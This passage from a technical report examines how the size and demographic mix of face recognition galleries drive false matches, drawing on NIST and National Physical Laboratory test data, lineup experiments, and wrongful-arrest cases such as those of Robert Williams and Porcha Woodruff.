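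This was an early test on one model and small galleries. The threshold was also far looser than most identification systems would use, though in the formula a gallery of 2,000 at one in a thousand is equivalent to a gallery of two million at one in a million. The experiment cannot show whether real false matches behave the same way at strict thresholds, where the remaining ones are more likely to be between very similar people. The researchers had also removed twins, duplicates and wrongly labelled images, which real galleries contain.

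Two years later, Mansfield (2023) applied the same reasoning in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The study reported trials by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, of the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The test gallery held 178,000 custody images, with equal numbers from each demographic group. Real watchlists were much smaller and not balanced, so Mansfield worked out how many wrong people an average search returned from each combination of sex and ethnicity. He then scaled each number to match the make-up of a typical watchlist, which he based on arrest statistics, and added the results.

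For a watchlist of 10,000 with the Metropolitan Police's mix, at a threshold of 0.56, the estimated false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 1 in 920 for Black women and about 1 in 1,000 for Black men and Asian men. It was 1 in 5,800 for White men and under 1 in 10,000 for White women. For a South Wales watchlist of 1,000, it was below 1 in 30,000 for every group. At the software's default threshold of 0.60, the highest estimate for the Metropolitan Police watchlist was 1 in 4,300, for Black men.

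These figures are useful because they refer to a particular kind of gallery, but they rest on little data. In almost 4,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery, the photographs of only four people produced a false match at 0.60. Mansfield also scaled the results down to a list of 10,000 without running the searches on a list of that size, and London's lists are now often larger.

NIST's demographic test gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 10,675 West African women, so an algorithm with the same false match rate (FMR) for both groups would still produce nearly nine times as many false positives for East Asian women. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST divides each group's false positive identification rate (FPIR) by the number of its members in the gallery and calls the result the implied FMR. An auditor who already knew the FMRs could use the same equations to estimate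 how many people of each group a closed gallery holds, from the results of enough searches for people known not to be in it.

### Where the assumptions fail

According to NIST, the formula that predicts the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from a 1:1 test and the size of the gallery fails for a significant minority of algorithms, which skip comparisons or adjust their scores to the gallery. Some keep the FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, which also reduces the differences between groups. In one NIST illustration of score adjustment, the best candidate's score rises from 9.81 to 10 and the runner-up's falls from 6.63 to 5.03. For such products, the only way to find the FPIR is to run searches against the gallery itself.

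The gallery size N is ambiguous when people have more than one photograph on file. Suppose a gallery holds four photographs each of 100,000 people, and the FMR is one in a million. The FPIR is 9.5% if N counts people and 33% if it counts photographs. The true figure should lie between the two, because a stranger who resembles one picture of someone is likely to resemble the other three. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) treats the number of people and the number of images per person as separate kinds of imbalance, and finds that they affect accuracy differently. If police arrest one group more often, its members may have more photographs each as well as more members in the gallery.

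Tests can also count a correct match as an error when one person is enrolled under two identities. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the head of NIST's face recognition tests, attributes some of the highest scores between supposedly different people to such duplicates. Grother also names twins and siblings as a cause of high scores. About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, and no realistic threshold keeps identical twins apart. A gallery that includes many members of the same families will therefore produce more false matches than one made up of random strangers.

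The last assumption, that the FMR stays the same at a given threshold, can fail. Image quality alone can change the FMR: Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a photograph of somebody else. Age can change it too. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm in NIST's tests had an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Operators often take their threshold from the vendor, which may have calibrated it on a very different population from the one the operators enrol and search.

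### Searches without a threshold

When police request a fixed-length candidate list with no threshold, the FPIR is 100% for every group, because the search always returns someone. FPIR therefore shows no difference between groups, and the formulas above don't help.

The size and mix of the gallery still affect how convincing the false matches are. Argueta and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that the highest scores among strangers rise as the gallery grows, while the scores of true mates hardly change. The best match among a million strangers will look more like the suspect than the best among a thousand. Similarly, a suspect from a heavily enrolled group will have closer lookalikes in the gallery than one from a group with few people enrolled. Gallery size also changes the risk to each enrolled person. If the system always lists ten names, a larger gallery makes each person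 less likely to be listed on average, but makes those who are listed harder for a reviewer to reject.

Police have a reason to search without a threshold. A surveillance still may be so poor that the right person scores below any sensible threshold, and an officer who sees the list can still spot them. But with clear photographs, a threshold can be used without losing many correct matches. Mansfield found that with photographs taken in the street on a mobile device, a threshold of 0.66 would have kept all but five of the correct matches. It would also have returned nobody when the person was not enrolled, except in the case of identical twins. An operational search would do worse, because the test photographs were at most a day or two apart and the testers generally retook bad ones.

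### Remedies and their costs

The usual response to a growing gallery is to raise the threshold. If the 80/20 gallery grows from 100,000 people to a million, the FMRs must fall to a tenth of their old values to keep the FPIR the same. But a higher threshold also misses more people who are in the gallery. In Mansfield's trials, raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 cut the FPIR against the 178,000 images from 1.15% to zero, but the share of enrolled volunteers that the cameras recognised fell from 94% to 79%.

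NIST recommends setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest FPIR. This protects that group but leaves the imbalance between groups. In the 80/20 gallery of 100,000, lowering A's FPIR from 7.9% to 2.8% would lower B's to about 1%, if all the FMRs fell by the same proportion. A would still have nearly three times as many false positives per search as B, and the higher threshold would make the system miss more people from both groups.

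Drozdowski and colleagues suggest setting thresholds according to the demographic traits of the templates being compared, which could close the gap. But the identity of the person in the probe is usually unknown, so the system would have to estimate their sex and ethnicity from the photograph, and a wrong estimate would lead it to apply the wrong threshold. A stricter threshold for one group also means missing more of its members who are enrolled. The operator would have to recalculate the thresholds whenever the gallery's mix changed, and to defend in court a policy of treating a match differently according to race.

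Searching only the part of the gallery that shares the probe's sex or ethnicity does little to reduce false matches, because most of them already come from that part. In the 80/20 example, it would remove the 20,000 entries that are unlikely to falsely match A and leave the 80,000 that are more likely to.

The other approach is to change the gallery. Drozdowski and colleagues propose balancing it artificially, for instance with synthetic faces. Adding 60,000 synthetic members of group B to the 80/20 gallery would make the two false match rates equal, at 8.4% each, which is worse for both groups than before. If the system then discarded matches to synthetic faces, the rates would return to 7.9% and 2.8%. Synthetic faces could help more when the system returns a list of fixed length, because they would push some real lookalikes off the end, but they could also push off the right person.

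Deleting 60,000 people from group A would bring both rates down to 2.2%. It would also remove three-quarters of the people from A whom the operator might want to find, although a police force that holds pictures of people it never charged may have to delete some of them anyway. Equal numbers give equal rates only if the software has the same FMR within each group, and in the MORPH test it did not.

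## Controlled experiments on gallery contents

Experimenters measure the software error rates that calculations like these take as given. They build a gallery, search it with photographs of people known to be in it or absent from it, and then change the gallery, the photographs or the software while keeping everything else the same.

### Galleries of up to 12 million people

The largest of these experiments are NIST's. For the March 2021 edition of its identification tests, Grother and colleagues compared mugshot galleries of 640,000 to 12 million people. They measured the miss rate (FNIR) at an FPIR of 1%, which usually requires a higher threshold for a larger gallery. The miss rate rose only slowly with gallery size. In larger galleries, some people were missed because a lookalike outranked them, and others because they ranked first but scored below the higher threshold.

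Some algorithms hold the FPIR roughly steady by adjusting their scores for gallery size. Because of this adjustment, an auditor can't conclude from a steady FPIR that an operator has stopped enrolling people. The lookalikes are still in the gallery, so suppressing them should still cause the algorithm to miss some correct matches.

The software has improved since 2021, mostly at strict thresholds. With no threshold, the best algorithms were already close to their limit. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023 the French vendor Idemia matched 99.88% of faces correctly in the test with 12 million mugshots. At an FPIR of one in a thousand, the two best algorithms of 2021 missed 3 to 5% with 12 million mugshots, while ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15%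 for the Japanese vendor NEC. The 2021 and 2024 results may not come from the same gallery, because NIST tests several kinds of photograph.

Comparisons over time are also harder because NIST closed its face tests until September 2025 to install new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. The test with 12 million people has since resumed, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertises first place in it.

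Some false positives depend on who is enrolled. Grother and colleagues took a gallery of 640,000 mugshots, added photographs of one twin from each of a set of twin pairs, and searched for both twins. Identical twins of enrolled people very often scored above the threshold at which only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returns a match. The software rejected most opposite-sex twins. NIST estimates that its mugshot collection includes hundreds of thousands of twins, so some of the people it treated as absent from the gallery must have a twin in it.

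### Old photographs and extra photographs

The age of an enrolled photograph affects misses more than the size of the gallery does. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. For every algorithm they plotted, misses rose considerably more over those 18 years than when the gallery grew to 12 million people. The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four years.

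People enrolled as teenagers are the hardest to find later. Grother presented a newer test in June 2026, with 1.6 million border photographs in the gallery and 3.8 million searches, both balanced by sex and age group. An algorithm that Clearview submitted in 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whom NIST had enrolled as young teenagers and searched for ten years later. People enrolled between 30 and 60 were the easiest to recognise. Other algorithms did much better, but the result is relevant to a company that keeps scraped pictures indefinitely, including those of children. As a picture ages, it becomes less useful for finding the person in it, but searches for other people can still return it. An auditor would therefore want the date of each photograph, which may be long before the crawler found it.

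Keeping several photographs of each person might help a system cope with ageing, and in NIST's first tests, galleries with every available photograph gave fewer misses than galleries with only the most recent one. NIST then removed bad images, such as profile views and tattoos, from its test sets. Misses fell for both kinds of gallery, but they fell further for those with one photograph per person, which became the more accurate. The extra photographs had probably been making up in part for bad data, since a person whose only photograph is unusable cannot be found, while someone with five photographs still has four others to match.

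NIST has since stopped testing the multi-photograph gallery because the searches take too much computing. NIST's result weakens the accuracy argument for keeping old booking photographs once the police have a good recent one, but it does not affect their other argument, that an old photograph is sometimes the only one they have.

### Who the gallery returns

In NIST's demographic tests, the FPIR for one group can be far from the average. A chart in Grother's talk shows a rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women when the threshold is set for an FPIR of 0.2%, or 1 in 500 searches. The software explains only part of this difference, because NIST's demographic gallery also holds so many East Asian women. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to enrol each group in equal numbers.

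The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that the Home Office commissioned of the software behind the Police National Database, version 5.5 of a product from the German vendor Cognitec. The gallery held about 180,000 custody images of some 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and White). The probes were photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They included custody-style portraits, snapshots taken on phones and cameras, and selfies. Mansfield had used the same photographs to test NEC's software, so the two products faced nearly the same task.

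Without a threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mate-present searches. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold to the 3,914 mate-absent searches.

The same month, the National Physical Laboratory published a second test with the same volunteers and essentially the same gallery. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) covers the software that the Home Office has chosen for a new service called Strategic Facial Matching. Idemia's algorithm ranked the right person first every time. Correct matches scored at least 3,981 and strangers at most 3,051, so any threshold between those two scores gave no errors of either kind.

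The table gives the FPIR, in per cent, at the lower thresholds where false matches occurred. The rate was zero for every group at Cognitec's strictest tested setting, 0.90, and at Idemia's 3,052. The two vendors' scales are unrelated.

| Group | Cognitec 0.85 | Cognitec 0.80 | Cognitec 0.75 | Cognitec 0.70 | Idemia 2,343 | Idemia 2,212 | Idemia 2,010 | Idemia 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
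| Everyone | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Women | 0.4 | 3.8 | 18.7 | 41.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Men | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 23.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Asian | 0.2 | 4.0 | 18.6 | 43.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| Black | 0.6 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 51.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| White | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 11.1 |
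| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 12.6 |
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Aged 12–20 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 13.5 | 33.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| Aged 21–29 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 12.9 |
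| Aged 30–41 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 15.2 | 36.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 15.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

At a threshold of 0.75, Cognitec's software returned a stranger in 38.5% of searches for Black women and 1.6% of searches for White men, a ratio of 24 to one. Idemia's ratio was two to one at a threshold of 1,860, which gave an overall FPIR similar to Cognitec's. The gallery was balanced, so its mix cannot explain these gaps. Most of the imbalance in the first test therefore came from the software.

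Raising Cognitec's threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 2% of Asian people, 9% of White people and 13% of Black people who were in the gallery. Among Black men, it missed 17%. The laboratory considers a miss nearly harmless to the person in the photograph, whom the police treat as not on file.

The group results rest on few people. Only 60 volunteers were Black women, and their 9.9% FPIR for Cognitec at 0.80 had a standard error of 2.6 points. The differences by sex, ethnicity and age were all statistically significant for Cognitec at 0.80. For Idemia at 2,010, only the lower rate for people over 41 was significant. However, Black women had two and a half times the FPIR of Black men at that setting, so a larger test might well have found a significant difference.

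### From the test gallery to the police gallery

The laboratory's report on Cognitec does not state which threshold police use with the Police National Database. The test gallery of 180,000 images is also a poor stand-in for the police one, where facial recognition can search about 16 million. If the software compares the probe with every image and doesn't adjust its scores, an FPIR of 0.2% in the test would rise to about 16% in the police gallery by the formula from the previous section, and 2.7% would rise to about 91%. These figures are rough, because the formula tends to overestimate FPIR and the police gallery has a different mix of people, but they show that a threshold with a low FPIR in the test may have a much higher one in use.

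If 3,914 searches produce no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08% at the 95% confidence level, which would rise to roughly 7% with a gallery of 16 million images. The uncertainty is larger than this because the searches involved only 401 people. The laboratory also excluded its one pair of identical twins from the mate-absent results, after finding that each twin scored as highly against the other as a correct match normally would.

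The laboratory went on to ask whom a false match would name. At Cognitec's 0.70 threshold, with equal numbers of probes from each group, 37% of the wrong people ranked first were Black women and 4% were White men. It then reweighted the probes to follow police arrest figures:

| Group | Share of arrests among the six groups | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
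| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. Both affect the results in this example. Matching the mix of probes to arrests cut Black women's share of the wrong candidates from 37% to 9%, but that is still nine times their share of arrests. The gallery stayed balanced throughout. A gallery built from arrests would contain few Black women, so their share of the wrong candidates would be smaller than 9%.

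By October 2025, the Home Office had planned to change to a new service running Idemia's software. Neither test report records a new threshold for the existing police searches or any change to the images searched. Better software would reduce false matches without anyone having to decide which of those images the police should have kept.

### Equal galleries in an earlier study

Two years before the British tests, researchers at Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology asked how much of the difference between groups comes from unequal numbers. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) used three open-source matching models (ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace) and MORPH, the collection of booking photographs described earlier. Their galleries were uneven, with about 6.4 photographs each of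 8,839 Black men but only about four each of 2,798 White women. They used each person's newest photograph as the probe and the older ones as the gallery.

For each probe, the researchers recorded two scores: the best one against the person's own photographs and the best one against anybody else's. They then measured how far apart these two sets of scores lay in each group, using a statistic called d′:

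d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the right person, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for the closest stranger. A larger d′ means that the software is less likely to confuse the two.

Next they made the groups equal, with 2,797 people in each and one enrolled photograph per person, and ran the comparison again.

| Group | ArcFace, original | ArcFace, equal | AdaFace, original | AdaFace, equal | MagFace, original | MagFace, equal |
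|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 9.98 | 9.55 | 9.54 | 8.98 | 9.23 | 9.10 |
| White men | 8.50 | 8.43 | 8.12 | 8.07 | 7.99 | 7.91 |
| White women | 7.28 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 6.40 | 6.54 | 6.17 |
| Black women | 6.93 | 6.82 | 6.44 | 6.41 | 6.07 | 5.95 |

Equalizing the numbers across groups reduced the differences but did not remove them. The gap between the best and worst groups fell by about a tenth with ArcFace and a sixth with AdaFace, and barely changed with MagFace. With ArcFace and AdaFace, unequal numbers accounted for nearly all of the gap between Black and White women, but for little of the gap between women and men.

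Averages can hide the rare cases that cause false matches, so the researchers also compared the extremes: the lowest thousandth of scores for the right person and the highest thousandth for strangers. By this measure, Black women did worst with all three models in the original galleries, but White women did worst with AdaFace and MagFace in the equal ones. A thousandth of 2,797 probes is about three people, so a few unusual photographs could have changed the order. The models are also several years old. The study gives some evidence about which group fares worst, but stronger evidence that the numbers enrolled distort comparisons between groups.

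### What a lookalike does to a witness

The errors discussed so far come from the software. In a criminal investigation, a person reviews the search result, and police may then show a witness a lineup that includes the photograph the search found. Argueta and colleagues tested whether a larger gallery makes the witness more likely to pick an innocent person.

One experiment used three galleries of booking photographs of Black men from the MORPH dataset, with 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. Black men were the only group with enough photographs for this. Eight men served as "suspects", and ArcFace searched each gallery for each suspect, ignoring his own pictures. The closest wrong face from each gallery then took the suspect's place in a lineup of six. For each suspect, the other five pictures, called fillers, were the same across the three galleries. They were moderately similar to the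 suspect, ranking 21st to 25th in the 5,000-image gallery.

The 104 participants were Notre Dame students. To learn a suspect's face, each studied one photograph and then sorted eight others into the suspect and other people until all eight were sorted correctly. After a short break, the participant saw the six lineup pictures one at a time and said whether each was the suspect, following instructions adapted from those of police and prosecutors in Portland, Oregon. Everyone did this for six suspects. Some lineups in the first phase contained the real suspect, and some in the second contained the lookalike from the largest gallery.

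| Lineup | Picked the suspect or lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real suspect present | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

The lookalike percentages correspond to 17 of 208, 18 of 208 and 21 of 104 lineups. Excluding lineups in which the participant changed their mind gave a similar pattern, at 6.7%, 7.7% and 18.3%.

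Picking a filler does less damage in a real case than picking a lookalike, because police know that the fillers are innocent, while a lookalike pick can lead to an arrest. Participants picked the real suspect 6.7 times as often as they picked the lookalike from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as often as the one from the largest. A witness's choice is therefore much weaker evidence when a search of a large gallery supplied the face. Police and courts generally don't take gallery size into account when they judge a lineup, and Argueta and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that does.

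The results on confidence are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On a scale of one to ten, people who picked somebody averaged 5.8 when the lineup included the lookalike from the 500-image gallery, 5.4 with the one from the 5,000-image gallery and 6.2 with the one from the 24,000-image gallery. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one (p = 0.012), but not than with the smallest (p = 0.205). These averages include people who picked a filler, so they don't measure confidence in the lookalike alone. When the real suspect was present, people who picked somebody were more confident, averaging 7.5. Those who picked nobody were about equally confident in every condition.

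The jump at 24,000 may not be due to gallery size alone. The two smaller galleries came from one release of MORPH and the largest from a later release, because the first did not contain enough suitable images. The average similarity between suspect and lookalike rose from 0.18 to 0.25 when the gallery grew tenfold, then to 0.41 when it grew less than fivefold. Earlier work cited in the paper found that accuracy falls roughly in line with the logarithm of gallery size, which would predict a smaller second step. Something else about the newer release may have contributed. For instance, if it listed one man under two identities, his second record would look like an extremely close lookalike. The second phase also replaced two of the eight suspects, so the conditions did not cover exactly the same faces.

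The participants were students who had studied clear photographs, sometimes for several minutes, whereas a real witness may have glimpsed a stranger during a robbery. The experiment didn't record the students' race, although people often find faces of another race harder to tell apart. Hairstyles confused many of the students. Only the largest gallery changed their choices, so the experiment can't be used to predict the error rate with 50 million images. However, all 24,000 images showed Black men, so for these searches the gallery was as demanding as a much larger one of mixed sex and race.

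Police departments often have a trained examiner choose from a candidate list before a witness sees anything. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would remove the effect, because the people near the top of the list look more like the probe when the gallery is larger. Experiments they review support this doubt. In one, professional examiners chose correctly about 70% of the time from the eight closest matches in a gallery of more than a million passport photographs. Another study found that better matching software made the examiner's job harder, because the wrong people on its lists were more alike. A third found that longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications.

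An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 instead bars police from holding a lineup for someone identified by facial recognition unless other evidence supports the suspicion. This limits the harm when a system matches a lookalike, whatever the size of the gallery.

### Gallery effects and probe quality

Most of the experiments above used good probes. Surveillance stills are often much worse, and probe quality matters more than the gallery for finding the right person. In NIST's 2021 tests, the best algorithms missed about 0.1% of people when searching for mugshots among 12 million others. When the probes came from kiosks for registered travellers, where faces were often cut off or tilted down, miss rates often exceeded 20% even for the more accurate algorithms.

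In a 2023 study, Bhatta and colleagues measured the effect directly by degrading the probe images while keeping the galleries the same. They blurred the probes in five steps and, separately, shrank them from 224 pixels square to 84, 56, 42 and 28. At the strongest blur, ArcFace ranked a stranger above the right person in more than 1% of searches for both Black and White women. At 28 pixels the figure was over 10%. The paper calls this a false positive identification rate, but everyone searched for was enrolled, so it is not the same as the FPIR used elsewhere in this report. The error rate differed much more between women and men than between Black and White people of the same sex.

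Degrading the probe image hardly changed strangers' scores, but it lowered the right person's score until a stranger outranked them. The size and mix of the gallery determine how high the best stranger scores, and the quality of the probe determines whether the right person can score higher. A still that works against a list of 500 may therefore fail against a national database. The study's figures probably overstate accuracy in ordinary surveillance, because the researchers located and aligned each face before shrinking it.

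Grother's talk suggests that poor probes can also raise strangers' scores. Besides the tiny face that matched the wrong person, it includes a test in which turning the head away from the camera increased both misses and false matches. The two sources may differ because Bhatta and colleagues degraded frontal portraits uniformly, while a face seen from the side or at very low resolution can be unlike anything the network learned to handle.

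A good probe doesn't help when the person is not enrolled. The lineup experiment searched with clear booking photographs and still produced faces that one viewer in five mistook for the suspect. In these mate-absent searches, the gallery's contents determine which innocent people the search returns and how closely they resemble the culprit. Whether probe quality or gallery contents matters more therefore depends partly on how often an operator's searches are mate-absent. A police force that searches a small local gallery for strangers from elsewhere will face the problem often, while a passport office checking renewals should rarely face it.

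## Misidentifications traced to gallery entries

In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, over the theft of five watches from a Shinola shop in the city in October 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. A face search had led them to the wrong man, and Williams's lawsuit produced the fullest public record of how a gallery's contents can contribute to a wrongful arrest.

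### An expired licence

The Michigan State Police ran the search in March 2019, using a still from the shop's camera. Their gallery held about 49 million images. According to King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, which Williams's lawyers commissioned, these included current and expired driving-licence portraits, arrest photographs from across the state and some prison photographs. Two matching programs searched the gallery, one developed by Rank One Computing in about 2018 and the other by NEC in about 2011. Each was set to return either 243 images or none, and both returned 243. Rank One's program ranked a portrait of Williams from an expired licence ninth. An analyst picked it from the 486 images, and a supervisor, who received only that portrait and the still, approved the choice in four minutes.

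The portrait from Williams's current licence was in the same gallery, but neither program listed it. NEC's program did not list his older portrait either, and an FBI system that the analyst also tried returned no candidates. King thinks the missing portrait should have warned the analyst, since both portraits were good quality and the newer one was presumably closer to how Williams looked at the time of the theft. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that if a person's other enrolled pictures do not also rank near the top, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery at all. A gallery with several pictures of each person therefore already contains a way to check a match, but the analyst had to know to use it. The Michigan systems do not alert users that a newer photograph exists, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). The ACLU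 is a civil rights group whose lawyers also represented Williams.

The documents establish all of this, but the effect of the gallery's size is an inference. King argues that a larger gallery contains more lookalikes and notes that this one had about four times as many images as NIST's largest test had people, but nobody reran the search on a smaller gallery. The probe image was also very poor. King estimates that the face measured 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes, and the analyst rated the image "poor". Nobody has established whether the thief was enrolled. If he had a Michigan licence, he probably was, and his photo may have been among the other 485 images.

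If the state had removed portraits when licences expired, this search could not have returned Williams's portrait. It would still have returned 243 images from each program, and the analyst might have picked another innocent man.

According to Williams's allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the report sent to Detroit gave no similarity score and none of the other candidates. The detective then put Williams's current portrait, which the software had not selected, into a six-photo lineup. He showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same footage, and the contractor picked Williams. A magistrate issued the warrant without learning that the match was to an expired licence.

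### A gallery of arrest photographs

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking while she was getting her children ready for school. Michigan Public (2025) reports that she was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail before police admitted she was the wrong suspect. The gallery held only arrest photographs, more than five million by a count made several years earlier. The search returned 73 candidates, including a 2019 picture of Woodruff. In the probe image, the suspect wore a hat and was looking to one side.

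Argueta and colleagues point out that a newer licence portrait of Woodruff existed, but a search of arrest photographs could not return it. They add that the victim was shown a third picture, from an older licence. The victim therefore judged neither the image the software had matched nor one showing how Woodruff looked at the time.

The ACLU notes that nobody knows whether the carjacker had ever been arrested in Michigan. If she had not, none of the 73 candidates was her. Limiting a gallery to people with an arrest record protects everyone else from false matches, but it also leaves out more culprits, so in more searches every candidate may be innocent. The people falsely matched are then those police have arrested before, and the ACLU argues that past overpolicing has made Black people too large a share of that group.

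The courts have not ruled on any of this. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed the suit against the officer who had sought the warrant, though she called the arrest and jailing "troubling for many reasons" (Levy, 2025, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*).

### Arrests since Woodruff's

Most later cases are harder to trace to a gallery entry because the public record does not show which picture the software matched.

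New York is a partial exception, since its police normally search only arrest and parole photographs. In April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams, who was accused of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. The New York Times reported that the software returned six possible matches from a blurry video still, and the woman then picked Williams out of a lineup. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone records placed him miles away. Booking records normally include height and weight, so the file containing his photograph probably also contained grounds to reject him.

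In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. A restaurant employee had picked his photograph from a lineup, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The face recognition search used FACES, which the Pinellas County sheriff operates with Idemia's algorithms, and gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports. King's report on the Williams case explains that a similarity score is not the probability of a correct match and that each vendor uses its own scale, but a detective could easily read the score as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

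A Kentucky case may lead courts to ask more about such searches. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If courts require police to corroborate a match, defendants will have more reason to ask which gallery the police searched.

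### Matches from a scraped gallery

Police stopped Randal Reid while he was driving near Atlanta in November 2022, on a warrant for thefts in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited. He spent nearly a week in jail. The Jefferson Parish sheriff's office later paid $200,000 to settle his suit, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

The evidence that the match came from Clearview is strong but indirect. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the sheriff's office was paying Clearview $25,000 a year. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Clearview as the developer in a Louisiana wrongful arrest that is evidently Reid's. The detective's warrant application cited only a "credible source". No public document identifies the web page from which Clearview's crawler took the matching picture.

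If the match did come from Clearview, Reid became a suspect because its gallery extends beyond Louisiana. He had no connection with the state, so a search of its licences and arrest photographs would probably have returned some other innocent person or nobody. Clearview's customers value this wide coverage because thieves cross state lines and a local gallery will miss them. But a detective can also receive the name of someone a thousand miles away and have no local knowledge to check it against.

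This seems to have happened again in 2025. In July, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee on a warrant for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Press accounts say that police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the facial recognition search with Clearview. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million over the months she spent in jail.

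### Two names for one woman

During a raid in Oregon in 2025, agents scanned a detained woman's face with Mobile Fortify, the phone app that immigration agents use to search border photographs, and it returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases this account on a border official's testimony. ICE had told members of Congress that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes testimony, apparently about the same woman, in which an agent recalled finding a "very similar person" called Maria and being unsure whether it was her.

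A likely explanation is that the woman was not in the gallery. People who enter the country without passing an official crossing may never have had a border photograph taken. In the experiments by Pangelinan and colleagues, disagreement about who ranked first was a sign that the person was not enrolled. One app returned two different names from two scans, which suggests the same about her, though bad lighting or an averted face could also have caused this. The gallery's operator could settle the question by checking for her picture under her real name.

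### One bad entry, 900 alerts

The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covers a whole gallery rather than one arrest. The chain told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the pictures they added were of poor quality. When a camera matched a customer to an entry, staff received a phone alert with instructions, such as to approach the person or call the police. They generally did not see a confidence score. In one shop, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

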